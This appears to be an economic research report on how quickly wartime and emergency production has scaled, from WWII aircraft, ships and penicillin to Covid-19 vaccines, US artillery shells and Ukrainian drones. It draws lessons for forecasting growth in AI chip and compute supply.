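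Ilzetzki therefore looked for changes in orders that were unrelated to how well a plant was doing. Military strategy largely determined whether the country needed more bombers, fighters or transports. In August 1943, for instance, the Army lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on the German city of Schweinfurt, which helped convince it that bombers needed fighter escorts. Ilzetzki predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, then compared lines making types that came into favor with lines making other types.

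A line that received 1% more orders for this reason became about a third of a percent more productive within a year. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labor and capital. If the relationship held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would become about 26% more productive but still need roughly 1.6 times as much labor and floor space to fill them.

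The effect was 60% to 100% larger in plants that had been using their capacity more heavily at the start of the war. Ilzetzki argues that running a full plant even harder is very expensive, so its managers gain more from changing how they work. Within six months of a surge in orders, the busy plants sent about 10% of their production hours to feeder plants, while the others did not increase outsourcing. Busy plants with large orders also seem to have been the most likely to adopt assembly-line methods. Longer hours don't explain the gain, because plants reduced their shifts after 1942 while productivity was still rising.

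The result for busy plants is less secure than the average effect. In the appendix to the published version, Ilzetzki (2024) added a control for plant age, and the statistical link between strategy and orders became too weak to support firm conclusions. The study also can't cleanly separate learning from the effect of larger scale, because the plants with the most experience were generally also producing the most.

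### Productivity in manufacturing as a whole

Economists disagree about whether the productivity gains in shipyards and aircraft plants extended to American manufacturing as a whole. Robert Gordon argues that they did, and that the lessons of the shipyards carried over permanently to the rest of industry. Alexander Field, an economic historian, disagrees. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) found that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. The second rate would leave productivity nearly a fifth below its 1941 level.

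Field puts more trust in the comparison between 1941 and 1948, two years when the economy was mostly civilian. It uses a standard formula:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth.

Output grew by 1.98% a year, labor by 1.94% and capital by 6.75%, which means total factor productivity fell by 1.4% a year. It had grown by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941.

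The result depends heavily on the capital figure. In an earlier draft, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), Field counted only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.9% a year, and got −0.55%. Adding government-built factories accounts for the whole difference. Much of their equipment was specialized for weapons no longer made in 1948. Including it is a fair way to judge whether the war benefited the postwar economy, Field's main question, but the result is weaker evidence about how well the factories worked in 1943.

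For the war years, the main difficulty is valuing the output. Weapons made up about 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 and had no real market price. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, gives the example of a factory that stops making B-24 bombers and retools for the B-29, which cost about three times as much. Labor per aircraft falls throughout the production of each model, but whether bomber production as a whole became more efficient depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s, and nobody has a good way to decide that. Wartime statisticians assumed that weapons prices were flat.

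Field accepts that the gains in shipyards and aircraft plants were real, including those on the Liberty ships. He argues that they were specific to particular products, while the switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages and hoarding, made industry as a whole less efficient. This is compatible with Ilzetzki's result, which compares production lines with one another and so leaves out whatever affected all of them equally. For a forecast of AI compute, Ilzetzki's evidence bears more directly on how fast one favored product can grow. Field's evidence is a reason to expect that growth to hurt other industries more than the falling labor per unit would suggest.

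### How much of the growth was learning

Counting in doublings makes it easier to compare the causes of growth. The 45-fold rise in airframe weight from 1940 to 1944 is about five and a half doublings. The larger workforce accounts for about four of them, and higher output per worker accounts for the other one and a half. The 17-fold rise in merchant ship production from 1941 to 1943 is a little over four doublings. The fall in hours per Liberty ship accounts for about one, and most of the rest came from adding workers and shipyards. The ship comparison is rough because very few of the ships delivered in 1941 were Liberties.

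Experience explains only part of that one doubling. Lafond and colleagues found an even split on average. If that split applied to Liberty ships, experience would account for about half a doubling, a factor of 1.4, and Thompson's work suggests that some of this was due to equipment too. The division can't be exact, because plants bought machines and changed their methods partly in response to the orders they were struggling to fill.

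Much of the improvement was also recovery from a poor start. The yards built their first ships on unfinished sites, with crews who had mostly never built one. At a 20% reduction per doubling of cumulative output, the hours per ship fall by almost half between the first ship and the eighth, and a yard with eight ways builds those eight in a single round. Measuring from the first ship therefore gives about twice the gain of measuring from the eighth. A new fab can also improve quickly as its yield rises, but much of that early gain only brings it up to the level of established fabs.

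## Vaccines, artillery shells and drones

Aircraft plants and shipyards grew mainly by adding workers, floor space and equipment. For penicillin, Covid-19 vaccines and artillery shells, the harder problem was often getting a process to work, or finding a material that few suppliers still made. Ukrainian drone makers largely avoided both problems and could start almost at once.

### Penicillin

American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. It grew 78-fold in the first year and 4.3-fold in the second, compared with 7.4-fold for merchant ships in their best year. Time's *Penicillin Production*, from 1944, reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May of that year, 250 times as much as a year earlier, so output had doubled about every six weeks.

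Penicillin is the most extreme example of fast growth from a small base. A unit is 0.6 millionths of a gram of pure penicillin, so output was about 13 kilograms in 1943 and about 4 metric tons in 1945. In September 1943, BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943) reported that the country could treat only a few hundred cases a week and that manufacturers sometimes lost batches during refining. Growth slowed once the industry was large, but it was still fast. Bangladesh Post gives 133,229 billion units for 1949, which implies that output multiplied by about 2.1 a year after 1945, without a wartime emergency.

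The mold that makes penicillin needs air, so the first producers grew it on the surface of a liquid. This took thousands of glass flasks or milk bottles a day, according to MIT Technology Review, and doubling output meant doubling the bottles and the space. Researchers at a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, developed deep-tank fermentation, in which the mold grows throughout a large tank while machinery stirs the liquid and pumps air through it. The laboratory also found that a by-product of corn processing was a cheap and very effective food for the mold, and it found a more productive strain on a rotting melon from a local market.

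The output of a tank is then

penicillin per batch = volume of liquid × penicillin per liter × share recovered in purification.

For penicillin, yield refers to the second and third terms. In March 1944 Pfizer began production in a former ice factory in Brooklyn with 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each, National Geographic reports, or about 477,000 liters in total. If the liquid contained 100 units per milliliter and half of that survived purification, filling the tanks once would give about 24 billion units, more than the United States made in all of 1943. Early strains produced only a few units per milliliter, while the best strains at the end of the war produced several hundred, so the same tanks could make perhaps a hundred times as much penicillin.

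The research on penicillin took much longer than building the plants. Penicillin plants had a top priority rating for construction by September 1943, and Pfizer's Brooklyn plant opened six months later. Pfizer already used deep tanks to make gluconic acid, an industrial chemical, which helped. Howard Florey and Norman Heatley had brought the mold from Oxford to the United States in July 1941, 32 months before the plant opened.

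A chip fab has much less to gain from higher yield. If 80% of the dies on a wafer already work, perfect yield would raise output by only a quarter. Better chip designs are a closer parallel because they also increase what a given plant can produce, but they have multiplied that output by about 1.6 a year rather than by a hundred in four years.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed was the US program to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. The government launched it in May 2020 and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before any large trial had reported results.

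| Company | First large order | Doses ordered | First used in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, May 2020 | 300 million | Never authorized |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | 100 million | July 2022 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | $2.1 billion, July 2020 | 100 million | Never authorized |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.0 billion, August 2020 | 100 million | March 2021 |
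| Moderna | $1.5 billion, August 2020 | 100 million | December 2020 |

The orders covered 800 million doses, but only 300 million were from companies whose vaccines Americans could get by the spring of 2021. Buying six vaccines was a sensible way to insure against failure, and it let companies build production lines during the trials. The government took on Moderna's risk by paying for development and manufacturing along the way, while Pfizer took its own risk by financing its expansion and would be paid only for authorized doses.

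Vaccine deliveries started well below what officials had promised and then caught up. In the fall of 2020, officials expected about 40 million doses by the end of December. Pfizer had halved its worldwide target for the year, from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because scaling up its raw material supply took longer than expected. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted roughly the following deliveries in the United States.

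| Month | Doses delivered (million) | Total so far (million) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 12 | 12 |
| January 2021 | 38 | 50 |
| February 2021 | 46 | 96 |
| March 2021 | 100 | 196 |

Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply 200 million doses by the end of March. The total supplied came close to that, including some doses from Johnson & Johnson. A forecaster looking only at December would have thought the program was failing, and one extrapolating the eightfold rise from December to March would have predicted far more doses than anybody needed.

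As with penicillin, the amount of active material was tiny. Moderna's vaccine used 100 micrograms per dose of mRNA, the molecule that carries its genetic instructions, so 100 million doses needed 10 kilograms. The plants could be small, and many of the buildings already existed. Moderna signed a manufacturing agreement with the Swiss contractor Lonza in May 2020, and Lonza made its first batches in New Hampshire that July.

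Finished equipment was not enough, though. Before a contractor's plant could supply the public, it had to go through qualification, the tests that show whether a plant makes a product to specification:

1. The vaccine's developer handed over its process, test methods and materials specifications.
2. The contractor installed the equipment, trained its staff and ran trial batches.
3. It made several full-scale batches in a row and showed that they matched the vaccine used in the trials.
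4. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the results and the plant before it allowed the doses to be used.

Companies did much of this during the trials, which saved months. They didn't skip it, and one plant shows why.

The government had supported a plant in Baltimore owned by Emergent BioSolutions since 2012 so that it would have capacity ready for a pandemic. In June 2020 it reserved space there as part of a $628 million order, and both AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used the plant. In early 2021 material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses. The FDA had not yet authorized the plant, and Johnson & Johnson's first American doses came from the Netherlands instead. FDA inspectors found poor cleaning and poorly trained staff, and production stopped from April until late July. Congressional investigators later concluded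 that the equivalent of nearly 400 million doses had gone to waste.

### Priority ratings and who had to wait

Vaccine makers all needed the same supplies at once. These included sterile filters, the disposable plastic bags that line modern fermentation tanks, and, for mRNA vaccines, the special lipids (fatty molecules) that carry mRNA into cells. Before the pandemic, only a few companies made these supplies, and some of the lipids had hardly any commercial market.

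The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government a power similar to the one behind penicillin's priority rating. When an official attaches a rating to a contract, the contractor must fill that order before any unrated one if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date. The contractor passes the rating on to its suppliers, who must do the same. In February 2021 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the government had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. The government had also sped up visas for foreign technicians who installed equipment, and arranged for 16 Defense Department staff to help with quality control at two plants.

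A rating moves a buyer to the front of the queue but adds nothing to the total supply, at least at first. For example, Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, ran short for several months from December 2020 because Horizon Therapeutics' contractor had to use its production slots for Covid-19 vaccines. Foreign vaccine makers also waited longer for American bags and filters. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo. The United States had no formal export ban, as its officials said, but rated orders at home could have much the same effect on customers abroad. In June the US government dropped the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi.

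For AI chips, a rating could in principle redirect many more processor wafers from phones and laptops, but it would free up little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because AI chips already take nearly all of it. The act also has limited reach over plants in Taiwan and South Korea, where most of this production takes place.

Its other main power is to fund new capacity. The White House authorized such funding for munitions in October 2022, according to *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025). For shells, this power mattered more than the first because the factories themselves were missing.

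### Artillery shells

The 155 mm shell is the standard heavy artillery shell of NATO armies. Reuters found in a 2024 investigation that the US Army made fewer than 3,000 a month in the mid-2010s and, for about a year, added none to its stockpile. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Army set out to raise output from about 14,000 a month to 100,000.

The Army's figures and promises come from Defense Daily, Defense One's *Pentagon set to make 100K artillery shells a month in 2025* (2023) and Breaking Defense's *Army 'hitting stride' with 155mm production* (2025). The last figure in the table is from the Pentagon's inspector general, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

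| Date | Rounds per month | What officials then expected |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | – |
| Early 2023 | 20,000 | 70,000 by 2025 |
| September 2023 | 28,000 | 57,000 in spring 2024, 100,000 in 2025 |
| Mid-2024 | 36,000 | 60,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Late 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by October 2025 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | – |

American shell output rose about 2.6-fold in a little over two years and then stalled. The inspector general's figure for March 2026 is lower than the Army's figure for late 2024, perhaps because output fell or because the two counted differently. Over the full four years, output grew by an average factor of about 1.3 a year, lower than the 1.7 that Denain and Rivière give for American and European shells together.

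The early growth came largely from existing plants. Defense One (2025) reported that the shell factory in Scranton, Pennsylvania, quickly went from one shift to three and ran almost around the clock. After that, the Army needed new or rebuilt plants at several stages of production. A round's forged steel body, explosive filling and propellant charge come from different factories, and a shortage of any one limits how many rounds an army can fire.

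In July 2026 the inspector general identified the metal bodies of artillery shells as the limiting factor, Army Times (2026) reported. Four plants were supposed to supply them.

| Plant | Planned bodies per month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
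| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The two Pennsylvania plants account for exactly 36,000, so the figure for finished rounds may not yet include shells with Canadian bodies.

The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million. General Dynamics got the order in November 2022 and held an opening ceremony in May 2024, but by March 2026 the plant had not made a single shell body that met the specification. According to the inspector general, quoted in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, General Dynamics had bought available machinery designed for an older shell and tried to adapt it to the current one, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew this was risky but expected it to be faster than waiting for new equipment. General Dynamics now plans to replace much of the machinery and spend $200 million of its own money.

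The other plants had equipment trouble too. Scranton fell behind because of problems upgrading its machinery. Major General John Reim, who oversaw ammunition production, told Breaking Defense in 2025 that the new plants needed imported machines from a few specialized makers with long backlogs.

**Explosives.** No American factory has made TNT since 1986. By 2024 the only remaining TNT plant in Europe or North America was in Bydgoszcz, Poland, and it made about 10,000 tons a year. Each shell takes roughly 10 kilograms, so even if the plant supplied only the U.S. Army, it could fill about a million shells a year, fewer than the Army's target of 1.2 million. The Army had also contracted to buy TNT from a factory in eastern Ukraine, but Russian forces captured the factory in 2022.

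The Army made its position worse by trying to switch to another explosive, IMX-101, which is harder to set off by accident. It spent $147 million on a waste treatment plant for the program that it has never used. In July 2023 it went back to TNT, which it says allows 25% higher output. It announced a new $650 million TNT factory in the United States, which would take at least two years to build.

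The propellant that fires an artillery shell contains nitrocellulose, which is made by treating cotton or other plant fiber with nitric acid. The Army's only nitrocellulose plant, in Virginia, opened in 1941 and often breaks down. In 2012 the Army ordered a replacement, which was expected to cost about $245 million and be ready around 2015. By mid-2024 it had cost $399 million and still wasn't producing large quantities for military use.

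In October 2025 Reim called propelling charges the limiting factor. Nine months later the inspector general said shell bodies were. The Army was importing the right grade of nitrocellulose for the charges from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. It also opened new plants in Illinois and Florida, and brought back an older type of charge that uses a different grade. An AI chip designer short of one kind of memory might similarly get around the bottleneck by redesigning a chip to use another, with some loss of performance.

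The Army has been adding far more capacity for filling shells than for making their bodies. It expects to be able to load 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027. For bodies, its latest plan is 20,000 a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028. If the other three plants reach their planned rates, total capacity for bodies would then be 100,000 a month, more than three years late. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office found no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the military needs (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

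Congress held up a $60 billion aid package for months before passing it in April 2024, but Reuters concluded that a decade of earlier mistakes contributed far more to the production delay. Cynthia Cook of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, agreed that steadier funding would have helped but said the Army would have had to give up other weapons to pay for it. Funding in 2015 could have kept plants ready, but the same amount in 2022 could not eliminate the years needed to rebuild them.

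Loidolt found the same pattern in missiles. The Army ordered new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles within 20 days of receiving funds in May 2022. But it hadn't bought any for 18 years, some electronic parts no longer existed, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Officials expected no deliveries before mid-2026. Production of the PAC-3 MSE, a much more advanced air defense missile, doubled from 2022 to 2024, because the Army had been buying it and investing in its production before the war. Loidolt compared only four missiles, and the Army may have bought more of those that were easier to produce. Still, the Stinger shows that fast contracting can't make up for a lack of parts and skilled workers.

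European shell production passed American production by mid-2024, when a NATO official expected 2 million shells from the alliance that year. *НАТО планирует производить 4 млн снарядов в год* (Бурков, 2026) reports a NATO plan to produce 4 million a year by 2027. But in November 2026 the German manufacturer Rheinmetall cut its plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about 1 million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan* (2026). Rheinmetall also lowered its 2030 sales ambition, so expected orders may have been as much of a limit as factory capacity.

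Russia started in a better position. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that it was making about 250,000 artillery rounds a month. It had kept its old gunpowder plants open after the Soviet collapse, partly by selling nitrocellulose for paints and lacquers. These civilian sales preserved equipment and skills that much of western Europe had given up. Russia still has bottlenecks, and Cazalet (2026), in *Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, expects the weakest part of its industrial system to determine how much it can produce.

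### Drones in Ukraine

Most drones Ukraine makes are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small quadcopters that pilots steer using a live camera feed. Official production figures for all drones are rough and don't always separate output from capacity.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 300,000 to 800,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | 4 million |
| 2026 | 10 million |

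President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year, and he set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Many people had doubted his first target of one million. In November, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimated that year's output at 8 to 9 million FPV drones, which is reasonably consistent with the 10 million figure. The implied multiplier for 2026 is about 2.5.

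A higher figure, from *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026), covers only deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency. These had grown to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, which is an increase of almost 270%, not the headline's 370%. Some of the increase could come from the agency taking over purchases that military units or charities used to make.

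Production of FPV drones could grow this fast because almost everything in them already had a large civilian market. A basic model consists of a carbon-fiber frame, four motors with propellers, a flight controller, a camera, a radio and a battery. Hobbyists had been building racing drones from the same parts for years. A small team can assemble one with a soldering iron, so production began in workshops. It then spread to hundreds of producers, so one workshop's failure did not stop the others.

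According to Denain and Rivière, the world makes about 7 billion cameras and 31 billion miniature sensors a year. Ten million drones with one camera each would use 0.14% of those cameras. Drones also have looser quality requirements than shells or vaccines. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and usually flies once, so an army can tolerate a fair number of duds. A workshop can also change the drone's design within weeks.

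Ukraine in effect relied on factories that already existed in China. This leaves it exposed to Chinese export controls, because China supplies many of the motors, batteries and electronics and has tightened its controls on drone parts since 2023. The approach also works less well for larger drones. Ukraine made about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Three hundred a day is about 110,000 a year, roughly 1% of the total number of drones, but each one can cost as much as a hundred FPVs. As with trainers and bombers, most of the difference in industrial effort doesn't show up in a simple count.

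### What had to be built first

| Product | Already available | Missing at the start | Time to large output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Buildings, experience with tank fermentation | A productive strain and a deep-tank process | July 1941 to spring 1944 |
| mRNA vaccines | Contractors' buildings, years of mRNA research | Production lines, trained staff, lipids | Spring 2020 to March 2021 |
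| 155 mm shells | Old plants with unused shifts | Forging lines, TNT, nitrocellulose | Target still unmet four years later |
| FPV drones | Nearly all the parts | Workshops and assemblers | About a year |

A product's complexity is a poor predictor of how fast its output can rise. An mRNA vaccine is far more complex than a steel shell filled with TNT, yet its makers went from almost nothing to 100 million doses a month in less time than the Army took to open the Mesquite plant. The vaccine makers could choose from several existing plants and needed only kilograms of the active ingredient, while the Army needed thousands of tons of explosive from an industry that had mostly closed.

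A finished building is also a poor guide to output. Emergent's plant in Baltimore and General Dynamics' plant in Texas both had equipment, staff and government money, but for a long time neither supplied a usable product. A forecast that counted their planned capacity from opening day would have included output that did not exist. New chip fabs also have to pass qualification, so their planned output deserves the same caution.

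AI chip makers are in a much better position than the makers of Stinger missiles were in 2022. Their plants are running, their suppliers have current orders and their engineers haven't retired. That makes the PAC-3 missile, whose production doubled in two years, a more suitable comparison than the Stinger. But chip makers lack the huge reserve of parts that drone makers had. Ukraine could multiply its drone output while using a tiny fraction of the world's cameras, but a similar increase in AI chips would require new memory plants first.

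## From funding decision to peak output

Every fast ramp began with a delay between funding and output, and the measured length of that delay depends on which dates are compared. In the table, "funding" is when a government committed money to the expansion, "first contract" is the first large production order under it, and "first unit" is the first finished product ready for use. "Half of peak" and "peak" refer to monthly output.

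| Product | Funding | First contract | First unit | Half of peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | June 1940 | Summer 1940 | Already in production | November 1942 | March 1944 |
| US merchant ships (Liberty program) | Early 1941 | March 1941 | December 1941 | Autumn 1942 | Late 1943 |
| US tanks | Summer 1940 | August 1940 | April 1941 | Second half of 1942 | End of 1942 |
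| US penicillin | 1941 (research), 1943 (plants) | 1943 (plants) | 1942, in tiny amounts | About the end of 1944 | Still rising in 1945 |
| Covid-19 vaccines in the US | Spring 2020 | May 2020 | December 2020 | February or March 2021 | Spring 2021 |
| US 155 mm shells | 2022 | By November 2022 | Already in production | Early 2023 | Late 2024, at 40% of target |

Vaccines took about 11 months from funding to peak, tanks two and a half years, ships nearly three years and aircraft nearly four.

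Several of these dates are open to dispute. Congress voted money for aircraft in June 1940, but British and French money had been expanding American plants since before the war. Aircraft output passed half of its peak in November 1942 when measured by number of aircraft, but probably not until the spring of 1943 when measured by weight. Penicillin output was still rising when the war ended, so its half-of-peak date uses the 1945 average as the peak. The tank dates are rough, partly because the government's production index combined tanks with trucks.

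Shell production looks fast on this measure because its peak was so low. Output reached half of that peak within about a year, but it has yet to reach 50,000 rounds a month, which is half of the Army's target.

Producing a first unit is weak evidence that high-volume production is near. Blakemore notes that Chrysler's first tank came off the line before workers had finished the factory's walls, but tank output took about 20 more months to peak. The time to peak can also mislead, because aircraft, tank and ship output all peaked when the government cut or redirected its orders. The time to reach half of peak output is a better measure of how quickly industry responded. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's *The Paradox of Planning* (1996) dates the peak of American ammunition output to January 1945. It attributes the late peak to the late onset of heavy ground fighting and to planners' underestimates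 of how long Germany and Japan would resist.

### The summer of 1940

In June 1940 Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft. Seven weeks later the Secretary of War testified that the government had contracts for only 33 of them, according to an official study, Allen's *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (1944). One hundred days after Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, the total was still only 343.

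Manufacturers were waiting for Congress to change the rules on profits and taxes. The Vinson-Trammell Act capped profits on military aircraft contracts at 12%, later 8%. Tax law also made new plants risky. A company normally deducted the cost of a factory over its useful life, perhaps 20 years. On a $10 million plant that meant $500,000 a year, so if orders stopped after four years, the company would have deducted only $2 million against its wartime profits. It could claim the remaining $8 million as a loss only if it later abandoned the plant, probably in a year with little profit to offset.

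The Treasury offered to settle the matter contract by contract, provided the Secretary of War or of the Navy certified that a plant would be partly or wholly useless afterward. The secretaries refused to certify something they couldn't know. In early July Roosevelt's advisory commission on defense proposed a four-year write-off for emergency plants, and within a week the president and the chairmen of both tax committees agreed in principle. But Congress was about to recess, and its leaders tied the measure to a contentious new tax on excess profits. Later that month Edward Stettinius, a member of the commission, reported that makers of light armor plate would not start work until they knew the write-off rate.

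In September officials were still arguing over a clause that could have forced a company to sell its plant to the government for as little as $1 if the company asked permission to alter it. The final law, which Roosevelt signed on October 8, suspended the profit limits and let companies write off a plant over five years, or $2 million a year for a $10 million plant.

The law came almost five months after Roosevelt's call, which was about a tenth of the time between the call and peak aircraft output. It also achieved less than its supporters had hoped. The Federal Reserve had found about $3 billion of private money available for emergency plants, but Allen concludes that the law's tax provisions did not stimulate large private spending. Privately financed expansion declined in industries switching to munitions.

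### The Defense Plant Corporation

The government had meanwhile found a simpler solution, which was to own the plants itself. In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender from the Depression years, created the Defense Plant Corporation. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The Army, the Navy or another agency asked for a plant.
2. The corporation paid for the building and equipment and kept ownership.
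3. A private manufacturer ran the plant, in many cases for a rent of $1 a year.
4. After the emergency, the military could keep the plant, or the manufacturer could negotiate to buy it.

The manufacturer had no plant to write off and no debt to repay if orders stopped. Officials had also designed a contract under which a company borrowed from a bank to build a plant and the government repaid the cost in 60 monthly installments. This contract fell out of use almost as soon as the new corporation began work. Allen thinks this was mainly because the corporation could set terms more freely.

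By 1945 the Defense Plant Corporation had spent over $9 billion on 2,300 projects, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*. American Affairs credits the corporation's investments with 71% of the country's production of aircraft and aircraft engines, 90% of magnesium and 96% of synthetic rubber. By the end of the war the corporation owned 10% to 12% of American industrial capacity. The Independent Institute cites an Army historian's estimate that war plant expansion in the three years to the end of 1943 equaled half of all investment in manufacturing facilities over the previous two decades.

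The corporation removed the delay in raising money, but construction and tooling still took time, and most of the aircraft industry's new facilities were not in place until after 1941.

AI companies can already raise very large sums, so government backing today would matter most for their suppliers. Memory chip makers have reason to fear being left with idle plants after a boom, as aircraft makers did in 1940. A government could take over that risk and perhaps persuade them to start building sooner, but the plants would still take time to build.

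### When every order was urgent

Once contracts and plants multiplied, manufacturers began competing for the same materials. The government tried to manage this competition with priority ratings, as it later did for vaccine supplies. The wartime ratings ran from A-1 to A-10, with B and C grades below. Officials had a strong incentive to rate their own contracts A-1, since nobody would blame them for a delay. Contractors tended to choose A-1 for their suppliers as well.

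By 1941 an A-1 priority rating gave a buyer little more than permission to look for materials. In November officials split it into ten grades, A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this priorities inflation. A rating determines who is supplied first, but if ten buyers hold the top rating and there is only enough steel for six, the rating doesn't determine which six get it.

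In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board to run the industrial effort and put Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, in charge. The board soon let the Army and Navy keep placing orders without its approval, partly because it lacked the staff to review so many contracts. In mid-1942 it tried making manufacturers report their orders and stocks so it could decide what each could buy, but this overwhelmed its staff too.

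The U.S. government took years to settle how to organize mobilization. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* counts four mobilization agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor, and dates the final arrangement to May 1943, 45 months after the first agency began work. The prewar plans assumed that mobilization would start with a declaration of war, and they called for giving the military power over industry that Roosevelt was unwilling to grant.

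### The feasibility dispute

A deeper cause of the shortages was that the services had ordered more than the country could make. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history, reports that as a result some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while others urgently needed it for anti-submarine ships. It also reports that manufacturers ran ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on the hard ones that had to go with them.

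Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, two economists at the War Production Board, tried to work out the limit by estimating what the whole economy could produce and how much of that could go to war. Nathan chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, headed the committee's research. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record their first estimates, from February 1942. With a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion, the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, but the armed services had scheduled $47 billion. For 1943, the estimated limit was about $60 billion out of a national income of $125 billion.

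By October Kuznets had raised the 1943 limit to $75 billion, but the objective for that year was $97 billion, including work left over from 1942. About $49 billion of this was for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, which the committee did not expect to cut. Without cuts to these programs, everything else had to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion, almost half. The board's chief statistician, Stacy May, checked the result against physical supplies and found that copper would fall 26% short and aluminum 14%.

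General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, was furious. He expected the 1942 program to finish only about three months late, and pointed out that changing the objectives would force the Army to recalculate its entire supply program. He advised keeping the economists' report away from thoughtful men. According to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the Hoover Institution's review of a history of the dispute, the Navy's procurement chief and the Undersecretary of War sided with him. The planners accepted that high goals could spur production, but argued that impossible ones encouraged factories to make the wrong things and builders to put up plants that nobody could supply.

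On October 13 the board decided to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the country could not carry out the program. Nelson then proposed $75 billion for 1943 and invited them to choose which deliveries to postpone into 1944, which was easier to accept than canceling orders. HistoryNet reports that the military conceded that its objectives should not far exceed estimated maximum production. The Army's supply program for 1942 had started the year at $62 billion and had since fallen to $40 billion. On November 12 the Army cut it to $31 billion, about what it actually received that year. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs submitted a smaller program for 1943. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) traces a key decision about the size of those forces to this dispute.

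The economists' total was close to the actual figure. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the board's figure for munitions, war construction and new war plants in 1943 as $79.8 billion. By that figure, Kuznets's estimate was about 6% too low and the original objective 22% too high, though the figures may not all use exactly the same prices. Forecasts for single products were less accurate. In the fall of 1942, a joint aircraft committee estimated that factories would have the capacity to build about 107,000 planes in 1943. Members of the Planning Committee doubted that estimate, and factories actually built about 86,000.

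The same check would be useful for AI compute. Each developer's data center plan may be realistic alone, but several developers may be counting on the same memory chips or grid connections. Adding up their plans and comparing the total with expected supply would reveal any shortfall.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board still needed a way to hold each program to its share. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, designed the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminum:

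1. Each claimant agency, such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, told the board how much of each metal its programs needed.
2. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity.
3. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors.
4. Contractors passed the allotments on to their suppliers, and mills filled only orders that carried an allotment number.

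Unlike a priority rating, an allotment rationed metal by quantity, so the board could see when it was promising more than existed. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel against an expected supply of 15.4 million. The board deliberately allotted more than that supply, 16.7 million tons, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. Agencies passed 15.9 million on to contractors.

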